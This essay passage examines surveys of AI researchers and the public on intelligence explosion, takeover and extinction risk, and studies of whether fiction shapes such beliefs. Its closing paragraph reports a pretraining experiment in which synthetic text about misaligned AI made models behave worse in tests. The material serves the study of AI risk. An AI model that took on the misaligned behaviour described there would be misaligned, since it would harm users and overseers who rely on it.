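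A reader could also expect slow progress until a machine suddenly wakes up, as Mike does in Heinlein's novel. Someone who takes the novel as a guide could, without contradiction, predict little change before 2037 and then an enormous change in one day. A question about the length of software tasks can't detect this belief. A survey would have to ask what people think happens after AI becomes as good as humans.

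The public is less hopeful than the experts as well as less impressed. About 42 per cent of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5 per cent of experts and nearly 70 per cent of superforecasters. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on surveys of AI risk, cites a 2025 Pew Research Center survey that put the figures at only 17 per cent for the public and 56 per cent for experts. The large difference between the two results for the public suggests that the sample and the answers offered matter a great deal, but experts were more hopeful than the public in both surveys.

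### What AI researchers think of an intelligence explosion

Researchers have been answering survey questions about a machine takeover since at least 1972, when Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists. Of those who answered his question about the risk of intelligent machines eventually taking over human affairs, about half called it negligible, and most of the others called it substantial.

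Müller and Bostrom recount Michie's poll in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) and report their own, carried out in 2012 and 2013. They asked four groups how soon superintelligence would follow human-level AI, and received 170 responses. AI Impacts, the research organisation behind *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, later asked a similar question in surveys of people who had published at leading AI conferences. The median answers follow.

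| Survey | Chance of AI far better than humans within 2 years of human-level AI | Chance within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 10% | 75% |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 10% | 50% |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 10% | 60% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 10% | 60% |

The surveys define human-level AI differently. Müller and Bostrom required it to do most human professions as well as a typical person, while AI Impacts required it to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Still, the estimated chance of a takeoff within two years stayed at 10 per cent over a decade in which AI changed enormously. A takeoff lasting weeks would also fall within two years, so a consistent researcher can't consider Skynet's schedule more likely than a two-year takeoff.

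Opinions also varied between the groups Müller and Bostrom surveyed. The median estimate of the chance of superintelligence within 30 years was 90 per cent among participants at conferences on artificial general intelligence, who are committed to building human-level AI, and 50 per cent among the most cited AI researchers.

AI Impacts also put Good's idea to its respondents more directly. In its version, AI systems do nearly all research and development, and their improvements speed up technological progress, including progress in AI. Within five years, this loop could make technological progress more than ten times as fast. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median respondent thought this argument had about an even chance (41 to 60 per cent) of being broadly correct. But the median estimate of the chance of such explosive progress within two years of human-level AI was only 20 per cent.

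These answers are easier to reconcile if researchers think the loop would take time to get going. If progress immediately became ten times as fast, two years would bring 20 years' worth of progress, and a 10 per cent chance of AI pulling far ahead of people in that time would be oddly low. Alternatively, researchers may not have compared their answers, since each question went to only a few hundred of the 2,778 participants.

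The 2023 survey had a response rate of 15 per cent. Its journal version, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues), finds that most groups responded at similar rates, which is somewhat reassuring. The effect of wording is more worrying. Researchers gave a 50 per cent chance that machines could do every task better than people by 2047, but when asked about every occupation, they gave the same chance only by 2116, although an occupation is more or less a collection of tasks.

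AI Impacts published its next survey in September 2026, using answers that 1,580 researchers gave in December 2024. According to Portfolio, the forecast date for AI to be able to do every task had moved from 2047 to 2042, and the date for every occupation had moved to 2098. An earlier date doesn't imply a faster takeoff, because human-level AI could arrive in 2042 and improve slowly, or arrive in 2098 and surpass everyone within a week.

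The researchers had also become more worried. Their median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, rose from 5 to 10 per cent in a year. Yet 83 per cent of them considered fake information a serious concern, compared with 46 per cent for a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. In a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern when they could write whatever they liked. People can agree that a danger is real when a questionnaire mentions it, even if they seldom think about it otherwise, and this presumably applies to the public too.

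The survey of December 2024 is too old to capture researchers' reactions to AI that does much of a laboratory's own research. A smaller survey by the news site Cybernews, from the first nine days of October 2026, asked 103 researchers about recursive self-improvement by name. According to Playtech's Romanian article *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 26.2 per cent said it already exists, and another 21.4 per cent expected it within two years. Only 2.9 per cent said it would never happen.

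These figures are less dramatic than they sound. The definition required only that a system help to create a better version of itself, which could then continue the process with little human involvement. Only 5.9 per cent of the researchers thought superintelligence existed, so most of those who believed the loop had started didn't believe it had already led to an explosion. The 26.2 per cent was also only 27 people. Even if the survey sample had been random, the margin of error would have been about 8 percentage points either way.

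Interviews give a better idea of why researchers disagree. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. The interviewees broadly agreed that AI would move from assisting researchers to doing research alone, but disagreed about what would follow. University researchers were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies, who can see unpublished results but also have reasons to believe in their employers' plans.

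Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, reports on a September paper in which Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic urge governments to prepare for an intelligence explosion. GovAI's summary of the paper, *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, defines this as years of AI progress in months or less. It argues that only thousands of people do AI research today, whereas copies of an AI could add the equivalent of millions more researchers.

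In November, after METR estimated that AI had helped to roughly double the pace of progress at Anthropic, Daniel Kokotajlo of *AI 2027* said the explosion seems to be coming "in 2027 after all", according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). But he and the people around him have thought about this for years and aren't typical of AI researchers, let alone of the public.

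### Does fiction change what people think?

Most studies of fiction's influence ask people what they have watched and compare the answers with their attitudes. In one such study, *The Hollywood Robot Syndrome* (2016), S. Shyam Sundar and colleagues surveyed 379 older adults with an average age of 66. Those who recalled more robots from films felt less anxious about robots. Those who remembered a humanlike robot, or one they felt sorry for, also had more positive attitudes.

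*Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact?* (2018), by Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, reports a relationship in the other direction for autonomous weapons. People who had watched more films about frightening armed AIs were more opposed to such weapons. Young and Carpenter also ran a survey experiment to test whether bringing science fiction to mind changed people's views. The paper's subtitle gives the answer as "Yes and No", so the study doesn't support the simple claim that reminding people of *The Terminator* turns them against military robots.

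The two results are compatible, because one concerned a domestic robot and the other an autonomous weapon, and the films differed too. But together they make it hard to generalize about the effect of science fiction. A viewer who remembers the protective machine in *Terminator 2* may view robots more warmly than one who remembers Skynet.

Neither correlation shows what causes what. People who already like robots may seek out films about them and remember more of those films, and people who dislike war may notice frightening weapons. Karim Nader and colleagues raise a similar difficulty in *Public Understanding of Artificial Intelligence Through Entertainment Media* (2022), which combines focus groups with a survey of Americans. People who thought that entertainment depicts AI realistically were more likely to imagine AIs as emotional partners or apocalyptic robots than as tools for surveillance.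 The films may have persuaded them, or they may consider the films realistic because they already believed in apocalyptic robots.

An experiment can avoid this problem by assigning the story at random. Martina Mara and Markus Appel did this in *Science Fiction Reduces the Eeriness of Android Robots* (2015). Participants who read a science fiction story before meeting a humanlike robot found it less eerie than those who read factual information or nothing. This is better evidence that a story can change a reaction. But the experiment measured reactions to a robot in the same room soon after reading, and one friendly story is very different from decades of films about machine rebellions. Small experiments are also imprecise. A study with 25 people in each group is likely to detect an effect only if it is at least about 0.8 standard deviations, which is large for a short text.

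No published experiment seems to have tested whether fiction changes beliefs about takeoff. The studies of robots and weapons measure anxiety, eeriness or support for a policy, and all of these could change without affecting a person's view of how fast an AI might improve itself.

A suitable experiment wouldn't be hard to design. Researchers could randomly assign people to watch a story with a sudden takeoff, a slow takeoff or no AI, and question them a few weeks later. They could reuse a question that the Forecasting Research Institute and METR (2025) put to 8 experts and 10 superforecasters in a pilot survey. Respondents had to suppose that AI matches top human researchers at various AI research tasks by 2027, then estimate the chance that AI progress becomes more than three times as fast.

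The experiment would need many people. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of *d* between two groups in the share who expect a rapid takeoff, each group needs about

*n* = 15.7 × *p*(1 − *p*)/*d*²

people, where *p* is the share who would expect one anyway. If *p* is one half and the film changes the answer for 5 people in 100, *n* is nearly 1,600. A study of a few dozen people would almost certainly miss an effect of this size, although it could matter politically in a country of millions.

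Even this experiment would measure only what one more story does to people who have already seen many. Almost everyone in Britain and America must have come across the idea of a machine rebellion, so there is no good comparison group for measuring the effect of a lifetime of exposure. News also makes the effect of fiction hard to isolate. The CBS poll came out ten days after an AI researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and accused OpenAI and Anthropic of acting irresponsibly, so Americans who had read about him had a reason to worry that didn't come from films.

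Fiction may also have reached the public through experts. In *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, Geraci and Robinson (2019) write that science fiction contributed to the movement they call Apocalyptic AI, whose best-known popularisers, Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, predicted transcendently intelligent machines. They also note that Good, in his paper, advises readers to take science fiction seriously. If stories influenced researchers, and researchers then gave interviews about superintelligence, someone who never watches science fiction could still have picked up its ideas from a newspaper. A survey that compares viewers with non-viewers would miss this influence. Geraci and Robinson don't test how strong it was, and testing it now would be difficult.

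Journalists also keep the stories in circulation. Goode finds that they use Skynet both as shorthand for the dangers of advanced AI and to mock people who worry about those dangers. He doesn't think we should want to get rid of such references, because most people need an evocative story before they will take an interest in a technical subject. He seems right about what gets people interested, but the story may also determine which dangers they ask about, and *The Terminator* is unlikely to prompt questions about who checks an AI's research.

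### Stories as training text

Language models are trained on text that includes stories about AI, so the stories might affect machines as well as people. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Cameron Tice and colleagues tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, on different amounts of text about how AIs behave. Adding artificial documents about misaligned AI made the models behave worse in tests. Adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced their misalignment score from 45 to 9 per cent. Later training weakened both effects but didn't remove them. Because the researchers controlled each model's training text, this is clearer evidence of cause than any of the studies of human audiences. But they wrote the documents for the experiment and added large numbers of them, so the result doesn't show how much difference *Colossus* or *The Matrix*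 makes within ordinary training text. The study also didn't test whether a model could design a successor.
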